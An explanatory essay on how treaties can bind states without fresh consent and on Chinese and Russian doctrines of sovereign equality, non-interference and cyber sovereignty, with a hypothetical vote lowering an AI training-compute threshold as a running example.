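# Chinese and Russian sovereignty doctrines and binding international decisions

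## How a treaty can change a state's obligations without new consent

A state takes on international duties chiefly by joining treaties, and a treaty generally doesn't bind a state that hasn't joined it. But many modern treaties set up standing bodies that can later change members' duties, and under some of these treaties a change can bind a member that voted against it. Anyone designing an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide whether to give it this power, because the technology changes faster than governments usually ratify treaties.

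China's and Russia's attitudes to that power matter more than most states' because both are permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The Council's resolutions on peace and security can bind every UN member, and any permanent member can veto its decisions. China is also a leading AI developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such a treaty might end, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

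### Joining a treaty

The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called, so a "protocol", "charter" or "convention" can be a treaty.

A treaty becomes binding in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text. At an international conference, this takes a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. Helfer (2007) points out in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* that ratification is voluntary even for states that helped write the treaty and voted for it.

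A state becomes bound by a treaty when it formally consents to be bound. Its signature is enough if the negotiators agreed that it would be. Otherwise, the state usually ratifies the treaty, which gives parliament and other domestic institutions a chance to examine what the government has signed, or accedes to it if it did not sign. Once the treaty is in force for the state, the state must perform it in good faith and may not use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so, with a narrow exception for consent that broke domestic rules on who may conclude treaties. A state that has not joined has no obligations under the treaty unless it accepts them expressly and in writing.

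### Amendment, and the exception to the rule

The parties can amend a treaty by agreement. For treaties with many members, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention gives every contracting state the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to help negotiate it. The amendment binds only the states that become party to it. If A, B and C share a treaty and only A and B accept an amendment, A and B owe each other the new duties, but the old text still governs C's relations with each of them.

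This protects C, but it also splits the treaty. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, warns that parties to the same treaty can end up under different rules. Its example is an amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that enlarged the treaty's committee of experts from ten members to eighteen. When the amendment entered into force in 2002, it formally bound only the states that had notified their acceptance. The committee could not have ten members for some states and eighteen for others, so the parties treated the amendment as binding on all of them.

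Article 40 is only a default, however. It applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so drafters can write in a different procedure, which a government accepts when it ratifies the treaty. Fresh consent means a new act of acceptance for each later change to a treaty. Advance consent means that a state agrees once, on joining, to a procedure that can later change its obligations, before anyone knows what the changes will be.

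### Five ways a duty can change

Treaty procedures for changing obligations range from those that leave each state in full control of its duties to those that leave it very little. Ratified amendment leaves states the most control, because the parties adopt new wording, each government decides whether to ratify it, and the new duty binds only the states that do. Most treaties still work this way, which the United Nations handbook attributes to states' general reluctance to be bound by amendments they have not accepted.

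Under tacit acceptance, a state's silence counts as consent. The members adopt a change, the depositary (the official or institution that keeps the treaty's records) notifies every party, and the change binds each party that has not objected by the end of a fixed period. Two conventions on hazardous chemicals, for instance, allow a year. The right to object to a change and so stay free of it is called an opt-out. A state with an opt-out can still refuse the change, but its officials have to notice it and act in time, and its parliament may never debate it. Some treaties give an objection a much stronger effect. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, any state applying a regulation can veto an amendment to it for all parties by objecting within three months.

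When a treaty allows majority decisions without an opt-out, a member state loses the final say over whether it is bound. The deciding organ is often a conference of the parties, the assembly of a treaty's members. Fitzmaurice (2023), in a report on environmental treaties for the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, describes the conference as the supreme organ of the treaties that use it. She traces its spread to the years after 1972, when states wanted a more flexible way to manage environmental agreements. Organs set up by a treaty are called treaty bodies, and they also include councils and secretariats. If the treaty lets two-thirds of the conference decide for all members, the decision also binds the remaining third.

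When a treaty lets a majority bind all members, the details of the voting rule can determine which states are able to block a change. Certain amendments at the International Monetary Fund bind all members once three-fifths of them, holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve, so any member with more than 15 per cent of the votes can stop one alone. An amendment to the UN Charter binds even members that never ratified it, but it needs ratification by two-thirds of the membership, including every permanent member of the Security Council. China and Russia can therefore each block a Charter amendment, a power most states lack.

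Many treaty bodies prefer consensus, which is adoption without a vote when no participating state formally objects. Any participating state can therefore block a change. But if the treaty makes the result binding on every party, the change also binds states that kept quiet or stayed away, without ratification. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (Meyer 2014) accordingly distinguishes whether states decide as a group from whether the group can decide over a member's objection.

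A council made up of only some member states can make decisions that bind members that had no vote. Security Council resolutions are the standard example. Helfer groups European Union directives with them, as rules that a body makes under authority its members have delegated to it. Bodies whose decisions bind member states without the agreement of each are usually called supranational, a term that also covers conferences that can bind outvoted members. In 2014, Meyer found that decisions that formally bind dissenters "remain relatively rare" outside a few well-known examples, such as the Security Council and technical adjustments to the ozone treaty.

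Some proposed AI treaties would also let the rules change without new consent from every party. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. They keep it small so that few governments have to agree before the rules can change. Russia would start without a seat.

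The remaining route is the ruling of a court or tribunal. Unlike a rule-making body, which sets new rules for all its members, a tribunal decides what the existing rules already require in a dispute between particular states, and its ruling ordinarily binds only those states. In theory, then, a state can lose a case without any change in its obligations. But treaty language is often vague, and the tribunal's reading settles a point that the negotiators left open. Helfer thinks that most rulings of this kind match what states expected, but that at the margins an expansive reading can "fundamentally change treaty bargains". His example concerns reservations, the statements by which a joining state excludes some provision for itself. International judges have sometimes held a reservation invalid and then applied to the state the provision it had tried to exclude.

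A state usually consents to a tribunal's compulsory jurisdiction in advance, by joining a treaty that provides for it. The tribunal can then decide a case without the state's agreement to that particular case. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, if the parties cannot settle a dispute, either may submit it to a court or tribunal with jurisdiction. Drafters can soften this too by letting states opt out. A state joining the UN convention against organised crime may declare that it does not accept the clause on arbitration and the International Court of Justice. Rulings belong at the far end of the scale because no government votes on the outcome, although they usually bind fewer states than a council's decision does.

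### Whether advance consent is still consent

Lawyers disagree about how far a state has consented to these changes. Hathaway (2008) sets out, without necessarily endorsing, the argument that it has, because it voluntarily joined the treaty knowing that the treaty's processes would alter its obligations over time. Scott reaches a similar position in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, arguing that the innovations in environmental treaties stretch the traditional law without departing significantly from the principle of consent.

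Christian Tomuschat, a German international lawyer whom Helfer quotes, replied that a state can accept majority voting without accepting the substance of every future amendment. He called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". Helfer agrees, and Helfer's definition of "nonconsensual" lawmaking includes any new obligation that binds a member that has not affirmatively accepted it, whatever the member agreed to on joining.

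His reason is that international law has no police force, so a state can often refuse to perform a new duty it dislikes, and is more likely to refuse the more the duty limits its sovereignty. Requiring consent to every rule, however, lets states stay out and still benefit from other states' restraint. Binding unwilling states may therefore raise participation but lower compliance. Helfer argues that this trade-off need not arise where each state does best by complying, whatever the others do. Limits on AI training do not obviously meet that condition, because a state that secretly trained a larger model might gain an advantage from the others' restraint.

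Both camps agree that the later change legally binds the state. They disagree about how much the state's original decision to join can justify, and the answer surely depends on how wide a power the state handed over. A government can foresee a good deal if it lets a conference add chemicals to a list under criteria in the treaty, but very little if it lets the conference rewrite the treaty.

States have been wary of even mild departures from the requirement of consent. Helfer cites a UN review published in 1985 in which governments objected strongly to the UN Secretariat's suggestion that certain treaties take effect automatically, except for states that voted against them or opted out. In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Krisch found that international law on competition, climate change and terrorist financing had kept much of its consensual character, but that powerful states had increasingly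 gone around it through informal and unilateral methods in which consent counts for less.

### A hypothetical vote on a threshold

A hypothetical treaty requires international approval for any AI training run above a threshold of 10^26 operations. Operations are the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training, and their total is a rough measure of a run's size. The parties later vote by a two-thirds majority to lower the threshold to 10^25, with one major power voting against. A company in that power's territory is planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, which needs approval under the new threshold but not under the old one.

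The thresholds in the hypothetical treaty are within the range that people have proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include thresholds. Licensing or monitoring begins at 10^22 operations in one proposal and at 10^25 in two others, and bans begin between 10^24 and 10^27. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both of the treaty's thresholds. They also want the parties to be able to change the thresholds once the agreement is in effect. Better algorithms and data make models of a given training size more capable each year, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models.

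The legal effect of the vote on the dissenting power depends on the procedure that it accepted when it joined.

| Procedure in the treaty | Position of the power that voted against |
|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | Stays at 10^26 unless it ratifies the change; the states that ratify move to 10^25 |
| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Moves to 10^25 when the deadline passes, unless it objects in time |
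| Majority decision without an opt-out | Moves to 10^25 despite its vote |
| Binding decision of a council | Moves to 10^25 if the council so decides; it can stop the change only if it holds a veto there |
| Ruling of a court or tribunal | Keeps the figure of 10^26, but a tribunal could read the rule more broadly |

For example, a tribunal might rule that three linked runs of 5 × 10^25 operations each form a single run. Each is below the 10^26 threshold, but together they total 1.5 × 10^26, so the company would have needed approval from the start.

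Lowering the threshold adds a duty, but a vote could also loosen a treaty's limits. Finke considers a cap on training that rises in steps as the danger recedes. A power outvoted on such an increase would take on no new duty, but it would lose some of the restraint on its rivals that may have led it to join.

Whatever the procedure, an outvoted state may also be able to leave the treaty. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw unilaterally only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice for a hypothetical treaty between the NATO states and China, and expects that a signatory left with too little sovereignty would be more likely to break the agreement.

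## Sovereign equality and non-interference in Chinese and Russian doctrine

Whether a government will let others change its obligations depends partly on what it thinks sovereignty protects. China and Russia both start from two rules in the UN Charter, sovereign equality and non-interference.

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members. They are equal in law, whatever their differences in power. Nauru and China have the same right to make or refuse treaties, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which China and Russia both endorse, lists what sovereign equality covers. Every state may choose its own political, economic, social and cultural system, and must carry out its international obligations in good faith.

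Non-interference is the principle that no state or organisation may intervene in another state's domestic affairs. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter applies this principle to the UN, which has no authority under the Charter to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force in response to a threat to peace.

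The hard part is deciding which matters are domestic. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, considered this in a French-British dispute over nationality in Tunis and Morocco. It advised that the answer changes as international relations develop, and that a state's treaties can limit its freedom over a matter that would otherwise be domestic. On that view, a government that joined a treaty limiting AI training could no longer call a large training run on its territory a purely domestic matter.

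### China's reading

China's basic text is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. Premier Zhou Enlai put them to an Indian delegation at the end of 1953, and the two governments wrote them into the preamble of a 1954 agreement on trade between India and Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. China's current constitution repeats them. They describe how two governments should treat each other and do not mention international organisations. The People's Republic had no seat at the UN until 1971.

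In *Sovereignty in China* (2019), the historian Maria Adele Carrai traces the idea to the nineteenth century. Chinese officials learned the modern legal concept largely from an 1864 translation of an American textbook, at a time when foreign powers were extracting treaties that exempted their citizens from Chinese courts. Carrai argues that Chinese thinkers and officials reworked the concept repeatedly as their needs changed. China had formally agreed to those "unequal treaties", often after losing a war, so in 1949 the new Communist government claimed the right to review all of them and to keep, revise or cancel each one. Beijing did not regard consent given under pressure as final, which helps explain why Chinese texts are concerned with whether states made a rule on an equal footing as well as whether they signed it.

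The Law on Foreign Relations, in force since July 2023, turns some of this into domestic law. It commits China to the Five Principles and to performing its treaties in good faith, but it also provides that treaties may not contravene the constitution and that carrying them out may not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so these limits would give Chinese officials a domestic legal reason to refuse an obligation that still bound China internationally. The law also requires the state to carry out binding Security Council sanctions under Chapter VII, without requiring it to ratify each resolution.

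Xi Jinping presented the Global Governance Initiative in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. It has five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. Xi said sovereign equality means that all countries, whatever their size or wealth, should be equal participants, decision-makers and beneficiaries. This goes further than the demand for non-interference in the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, because it would also give every country a say in the rules.

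China's State Council Information Office set out the initiative at length in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper of 17 June. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said at its launch that the paper was meant to build broader consensus on reforming global governance, according to China Daily's *Nation outlines pathway to a more just, equitable world* (2026). China Policy's *PRC releases white paper on global governance* interprets the paper as part of a push for more influence over how international rules are made. The white paper claims support from nearly 160 countries and international organisations, a claim repeated in Xinhua's *China's ideas, actions increasingly resonate with intl community* (2026). This is weak evidence of agreement on anything specific, because the figure combines states with organisations, and a government can endorse sovereign equality without agreeing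 with China about how equal states should make decisions when they disagree.

### Russia's reading

Russia's current Foreign Policy Concept, which Vladimir Putin approved on 31 March 2023, lists sovereign equality and non-interference among the principles of a fair world order. It addresses the source of law more directly than the Chinese texts do, stating that universal legal norms should arise from the free will of sovereign states, with the UN as the main place for developing them. The Concept contrasts this with the "rules-based world order" that Western governments promote, which it describes as the imposition of rules made without the equal participation of all interested states.

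Other parts of the Concept are harder to reconcile with sovereign equality. It describes Russia as a distinct civilisation as well as a state, and as a great power with a special responsibility for global security. Lauri Mälksoo, an Estonian international lawyer, showed in *Russian Approaches to International Law* (2015) how old this way of thinking is, and how far Russian scholarship on international law centres on the state and on Russia's separateness from the West. In June 2022 Putin told a group of young entrepreneurs that a country is either sovereign or a colony, with nothing in between. If sovereignty depends on the strength to act alone, many UN members do not have it, despite the sovereign equality that Article 2(1) of the UN Charter recognises.

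The two governments also use the UN differently. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) finds that Russia has lost enthusiasm for most of the UN since other members used it to condemn the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and now concentrates on the Security Council. China takes part in the full range of UN institutions. Russia has also written limits on international bodies into its constitution.

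### The 2016 declaration

On 25 June 2016 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Sergei Lavrov, signed a ten-clause joint statement of legal principles, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2016). Before the signing, a Russian spokeswoman described it in TASS's *Russia and China to sign declaration on higher role of international law* as the first common statement of the two countries' approach to a number of international problems.

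In clause 1 the two governments commit themselves to the Charter and the 1970 declaration, and name the Five Principles as a guide. Clause 2 sets out their view of sovereign equality, under which states take on obligations "on the basis of mutual respect", must comply with international law in good faith, and have an equal right to take part in making, interpreting and applying it. The equal right to interpret is the contentious part, because it would let a government treat a tribunal's reading of a treaty as one opinion among several, even where the treaty makes that reading final.

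In clauses 3 and 4, the two governments condemn unilateral military intervention, interference aimed at changing a legitimate government, and the application of a state's laws beyond its borders where international law does not allow it.

Clause 5, on disputes, bears most directly on compulsory jurisdiction. States are to settle their disputes through means and mechanisms "that they have agreed upon". All such mechanisms must rest on consent, and states must use them in good faith, without "abusive practices". These conditions also apply to political and diplomatic talks where a treaty requires states to try them before going to court.

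The clause does not settle when a state must consent. If joining a treaty with an arbitration clause counts as agreeing to arbitration, clause 5 is compatible with compulsory jurisdiction. However, a government could accept that it consented to a procedure and still use the references to good faith and abuse to avoid it, by arguing that its opponent is misusing the procedure. The declaration does not say who decides whether there has been an abuse. If the tribunal decides, the original consent still holds, but if the respondent state decides for itself, it can withdraw its consent whenever it is about to lose.

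The remaining clauses mostly apply the principles stated earlier. In clause 6 the signatories reject double standards and unilateral sanctions, which they say can undermine Security Council measures. Clause 7 covers terrorism, and clause 8 covers the immunity of states, their property and their officials. Clause 9 calls for consistent application of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in a way that does not impair the "rights and legitimate interests" of its parties. In clause 10 the signatories promise further cooperation.

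The declaration's date explains some of this. China and Russia signed it 17 days before a tribunal ruled, on 12 July 2016, in the case that the Philippines had brought against China under the law of the sea convention. In the meantime, the two governments asked the UN to circulate the text, and United Nations' *Letter, 8 July 2016, from China and the Russian Federation* (2016) was issued on the day of the ruling. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) cited an analysis that called the declaration "a defensive political document" responding to the charge that both states had broken international law in Crimea and the South China Sea. A commentator at Lawfare noted that it has no legal citations and appears partly intended to justify the two states' own conduct. This is probably right about the motive, but both governments have kept to the text since.

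### What the 2025 declaration added

On 8 May 2025 the two governments signed a longer version of the 2016 text in Moscow, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). It reaffirms the 2016 text and repeats clause 5 almost word for word, but some of the changes matter for consent.

China and Russia now restate the Vienna Convention's rule that a treaty creates no rights or obligations for outside states without their consent. They also maintain that general international law still governs matters that a treaty, such as the law of the sea convention, does not cover. This position protects claims based on older custom rather than on the treaty, and it limits what the treaty's own tribunal can decide.

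The 2016 declaration condemned unilateral military interventions without mentioning any exceptions. The 2025 version condemns only those not based on self-defence or a Chapter VII resolution. The UN Charter allows both exceptions, but Russia had by then invoked self-defence for its invasion of Ukraine.

New paragraphs on officials' immunity commit each side not to help third states or multilateral bodies prosecute the other's nationals in violation of generally recognised international law. On arms control, the two governments insist that the existing instruments should keep their "consensus-based nature", but they also want a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an efficient system of verification. So neither government objects in principle to binding duties that outsiders check, provided it can block changes to them.

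### The shared argument and its room for advance consent

These texts share an argument, though neither government sets it out formally. States are legally equal, so no state may command another. A state therefore has only the duties it has accepted. An international body gets its authority from the states that created it, so it may do only what they agreed to, and any decision beyond those limits is not binding.

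Few lawyers would dispute that states are legally equal. But that equality coexists with large differences in formal power, including the permanent members' veto in the Security Council, which China and Russia defend.

The argument that equal states can be bound only by their consent is less secure. Equality rules out one state commanding another, but it does not rule out equals deciding by majority, as they do in the General Assembly on its budget. States also have duties under customary law, the rules that arise from general practice that states regard as legally required, and a new state cannot choose which of these rules apply to it. China and Russia themselves rely on customary law when they appeal to general international law in the 2025 declaration. Grigory Tunkin, the most influential Soviet jurist, answered this objection by treating custom as an unspoken agreement between states,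 which preserves the consent theory by greatly stretching the meaning of "agreement".

The claim about international bodies is close to the orthodox legal view. The International Court of Justice accepts that organisations have only the powers that states give them, but it also held in 1949 that the UN has powers its Charter does not mention when these are essential to its duties. An AI body set up to verify a training limit might similarly conclude that it needs to inspect data centres, even if its founding treaty mentions only written reports. China or Russia could reply that they never agreed to inspections. The outcome again depends on who has final authority to interpret the body's mandate.

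Advance consent satisfies each step of this reasoning as well as fresh consent does. Both governments accept the clearest example of advance consent, the Security Council's binding decisions, though it is weaker evidence in their case than it would be for other states, because they hold vetoes. The doctrine suggests that in any other body that can make binding decisions, each would look for a role in making the rules, a mandate narrow enough to show what it agreed to, and some protection against what it considers abuse.

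### The vote on the Pact for the Future

Russia tested support for its reading of non-interference on 22 September 2024 by proposing an amendment at the start of the General Assembly meeting to adopt the Pact for the Future. The Pact contains 56 pledges on subjects from development to security, and its annex on digital cooperation covers AI. *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action* (Ultes, 2024) quotes the amendment's main provision, that "the United Nations and its system" shall not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. This wording is close to Article 2(7) but explicitly covers the wider UN system. The Pact is a political document, so the amendment would not have created a new legal bar, but governments could have cited it against UN agencies that tried to act on the pledges.

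The Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that members take no action on it. Mexico seconded the motion, objecting that Russia had never raised the amendment during the negotiations. According to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions and 28 states not taking part. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia against the motion. China did not vote against it, but the UN's account lists only the states that did, so it does not show whether China supported the motion, abstained or did not take part.

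The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia's representative had already called the process a major defeat for sovereign equality, because the text did not have everyone's agreement. The African Group presumably thought sovereign equality supported adoption, since a large majority of equal states wanted to proceed. The next day, according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Vershinin declared that provisions of the summit's documents that had not achieved consensus imposed no obligations on Russia. The United States, unlike Russia, had joined the consensus, but it maintained that the Pact as a whole created no legal obligations.

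China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took a different line in the United Nations' *General Assembly Seventy-ninth session, 18th plenary meeting* (2024), calling the results "hard won" and urging members to carry them out. China thus declined to defend a sentence that closely follows its own doctrine when doing so would have isolated it from the African states.

Such splits are not unusual. Andersson calculated in *Friends Moving Apart?* that the two countries voted the same way on about 77 per cent of General Assembly resolutions in 2018 but only 67 per cent in 2024. In 2023 and 2024, China voted for resolutions on the new treaty protecting marine life in the high seas, and Russia voted against them. China abstained in votes on reports of the International Criminal Court, which neither country has joined, while Russia voted no.

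China and Russia have differed in a similar way in the Security Council. According to CEPA, Russia vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on Mali in August 2023, citing the wishes of the Malian government, which was working with Russian mercenaries. China abstained. When Sudan asked that year for the UN mission there to end, China voted to end the mission because it believes such missions need the host's consent. Russia also wanted the mission closed but abstained because the resolution allowed continued reports to the Council on Sudan.

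### The charge of selective application

The main criticism is that both states insist on these principles for themselves but do not apply them to others. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, which is hard to reconcile with any reading of territorial integrity or of the 2016 clause on unilateral intervention. China has abstained on General Assembly resolutions condemning the invasion, although a literal reading of the Five Principles would have required it to condemn Russia's actions. CEPA notes that Chinese diplomats combine respect for every state's territory with attention to the "legitimate security concerns of all countries".

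Russia replies partly with legal arguments. In 2022 Putin cited the Charter's right of self-defence and requests for help from two breakaway Ukrainian regions that Russia had recognised as states three days earlier. Russia also argues, as does China, that the accusers apply the law selectively. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, both without clear authority from the Security Council. In the 2025 declaration the two governments accuse others of violating countries' rights under a "false pretense" of the rule of law.

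The point about Western conduct is fair, but it doesn't make the invasion of Ukraine lawful, and Russia has used it inconsistently. Putin defended Crimea's secession in 2014 by citing Kosovo's independence, which Russia had opposed, and still opposes, as a breach of Serbian sovereignty. The Chinese lawyer Congyan Cai is more candid in *The Rise of China and International Law* (2019), where he treats exceptionalism as a habit of great powers, including the United States, that a rising China has also acquired.

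In *Unifying China, Integrating with the World* (2005), the political scientist Allen Carlson distinguished the different meanings that Chinese officials gave to sovereignty during the reform era. He found the officials unyielding over Taiwan and Tibet, somewhat more flexible about outside scrutiny of human rights, and most willing to compromise over the economy. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the organization's dispute panels. In April 2025 it used the same system to challenge American tariffs.

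## Cyber sovereignty and its extension to AI

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that a state has supreme authority over networks, data and online activity in its territory. China and Russia have worked out this form of sovereignty in more detail than most others. It matters for AI because companies train large models in data centres, and both governments hold that a data centre falls under the authority of the state where it is located.

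### What the claim covers

The Chinese government's *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* gives the fullest official definition of sovereignty in cyberspace, describing it as the "internal supremacy and external independence" that a state enjoys over the information infrastructure, organisations, activities and data in its territory. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, dates the document to December 2021 in *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*.

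In the same paper, the government divides cyberspace into four layers. The physical layer consists of infrastructure and basic services, and each state has jurisdiction over the part in its territory. In the logical layer, a state may set technical standards but should keep the internet interoperable. The application layer covers software and online content, and the social layer covers users and platforms. The paper does not mention AI, but under this scheme a data centre would belong to the physical layer and model training to the application layer, where states have jurisdiction over software development.

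Territorial sovereignty is a state's authority over its land, waters and airspace. Cyber sovereignty builds on this authority, since servers are located within territories, but it also extends to information that crosses borders. According to China Media Project's *Internet Sovereignty* (2015), China reserves the right to control information flowing across its borders, even if this might infringe the rights of people abroad. The 2021 paper also allows a state some jurisdiction over online activity abroad that has a "genuine and substantial connection" to it.

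Data localisation is narrower than cyber sovereignty. It is a legal requirement to store certain data inside the country, such as the one Russia has applied to its citizens' personal data since 2015. A government may adopt such a requirement in the name of cyber sovereignty, but it can also claim cyber sovereignty without one.

"Sovereign AI" usually means a domestic industrial capacity to build and run AI models, as far as possible with the country's own chips, data and engineers. Cyber sovereignty, by contrast, is a legal claim. A small country that buys all its AI from abroad has the same legal authority over data centres on its soil as China has over Chinese ones, but it has no sovereign AI. A state could also build its own models and still accept strict international limits on them.

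### How China developed the doctrine

The term entered official Chinese usage in June 2010 with a white paper, *The Internet in China*. The government declared that the internet within Chinese territory was under Chinese sovereignty, and that both citizens and foreigners there had to obey Chinese law when using it. It also supported creating an international body under the UN to administer the internet, and claimed for every country an equal right to help manage the internet's basic resources, chiefly domain names and numerical addresses. At that time ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinated these resources under a contract with the US government.

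In 2014 China promoted cyber sovereignty at the first World Internet Conference, a meeting it sponsors in Wuzhen. An attempt to agree on a consensus document there failed (Webster 2017, *Observations on China's New International Cyberspace Cooperation Strategy*).

Xi Jinping addressed the second conference in person in December 2015, with Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, in the audience. Respect for cyber sovereignty was the first principle that Xi (2015) proposed for the internet in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*. He said each country had the right to choose its own path of cyber development and its own way of regulating the internet, and to take part in international governance on an equal footing. He also objected to decisions made "with one party calling the shots". According to DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace*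 (2015), rights groups replied that China was only trying to justify its own efforts to enforce authority online. That is a reasonable objection to what Xi said about regulation, but it does not answer the complaint that a few countries had too much influence over the internet's governance, which governments with much freer internets have also made.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017) repeats much of Xi's wording and is more specific about what China wants from others. It calls for joint management of the root servers, the computers at the top of the domain name system, and for "universally accepted" rules of state behaviour made within the UN. Under the strategy, companies, technical communities and private organisations may take part in governance, but governments should lead, particularly on public policy and security.

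In the 2021 paper, China turned a political principle into a legal claim by declaring sovereignty in cyberspace legally binding. On this view, a state that infringes another's sovereignty, for example by penetrating its network systems without authorisation or disrupting its infrastructure, commits a wrongful act under international law. Britain's attorney general, by contrast, argued in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of intervention in another state's affairs. A foreign agency that secretly monitored training runs in a Chinese data centre would break the law on the Chinese view even if it damaged nothing and coerced no one, but might not on the British view.

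The 2021 paper also lists duties. A state must not knowingly let its territory, or computing facilities under its government's control, be used for activities that undermine other states' security or interests. Another government could cite this duty when asking what AI models a Chinese laboratory was training, although China did not write it with AI in mind.

### Russia's route to a similar position

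Russian officials more often speak of "international information security", which is broader than what Western governments usually call cybersecurity because it covers hostile information as well as attacks on computers. Russia first brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 1998. Between 2000 and 2022 it produced many proposals and several agreements on information security, which Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, describes as offshoots of Russia's domestic policies.

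The two governments combined their approaches in the International Code of Conduct for Information Security, which they and two Central Asian states sent to the General Assembly in 2011. Six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group led by China and Russia, submitted a revised version in January 2015. States that subscribed would pledge not to use information technology to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and to support intergovernmental management of the internet. The code was voluntary, and the General Assembly never adopted it. Western governments suspected that its references to political and social stability would be used to justify censorship.

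At home, Russia had to add state control to a network that had developed with relatively little. On 1 May 2019 Putin signed amendments to the communications laws, commonly known as the sovereign internet law. The law requires network operators to install state-supplied equipment that lets the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, filter and redirect traffic. It also provides for a national domain name system and lets the regulator take central control of the network when officials identify a threat to it. The law's sponsors justified it by pointing to the 2018 American cyber strategy. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the equipment to slow down Twitter.

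Russia wants an international treaty on information security. Its 2011 draft convention would have let each party set the rules for its own information space, and Russia circulated an updated outline at the UN in 2023. Neither has become law. The Russian diplomat Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told a General Assembly committee that Russia still wanted to discuss legally binding agreements. He proposed doing so in the UN's new permanent forum on information security, the Global Mechanism, which held its first plenary meeting in July 2026. He praised the forum's rule of deciding both political and procedural questions by consensus, which he said would ensure that every member state could participate equally.

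### Control at home and a say abroad

In both versions of the doctrine, states claim exclusive control at home and an equal say in international rules. The first claim is a reason to resist outside supervision, whether by foreign regulators, courts or inspectors. The second is a reason to support rule-making among governments, and to object when companies, technical bodies or small groups of states make the rules instead.

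The claim to control networks at home can conflict with the claim to an equal say in international rules. Any binding international rule about domestic networks takes away some of that control, and there would be no point in having a say in a rule that took away none. China and Russia can reconcile the two claims by helping to write a rule and then choosing whether to accept it. That works less well once the rule exists and other states want to change it. States with an equal say could decide by majority, and the Chinese paper calls for a system that reflects the wishes of "the majority of countries". Russia prefers consensus, which gives every state an equal power to block a decision. A government that cares mainly about control at home would choose consensus, even though it lets one state block what nearly two hundred others want.

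Critics also tend to treat the two claims as one. In the American military journal *PRISM*, Hao lists the usual objections, that cyber sovereignty would break the internet into national pieces, restrict free speech and exclude the private groups that help run the network. The first two are objections to control at home. The third is an objection to leaving the rules to governments, and it has some force for AI, since a few companies know more about the most capable models than most governments do.

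### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia has had one clear success in turning these ideas into a global treaty. Interfax (2025), a Russian news agency, credits the UN Convention against Cybercrime to an initiative of Russia's Prosecutor General's Office. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted to start the process over the opposition of the United States and the European Union, and it adopted the text five years later without a vote. The convention requires its parties to criminalize acts such as hacking and online fraud, and to help each other obtain electronic evidence.

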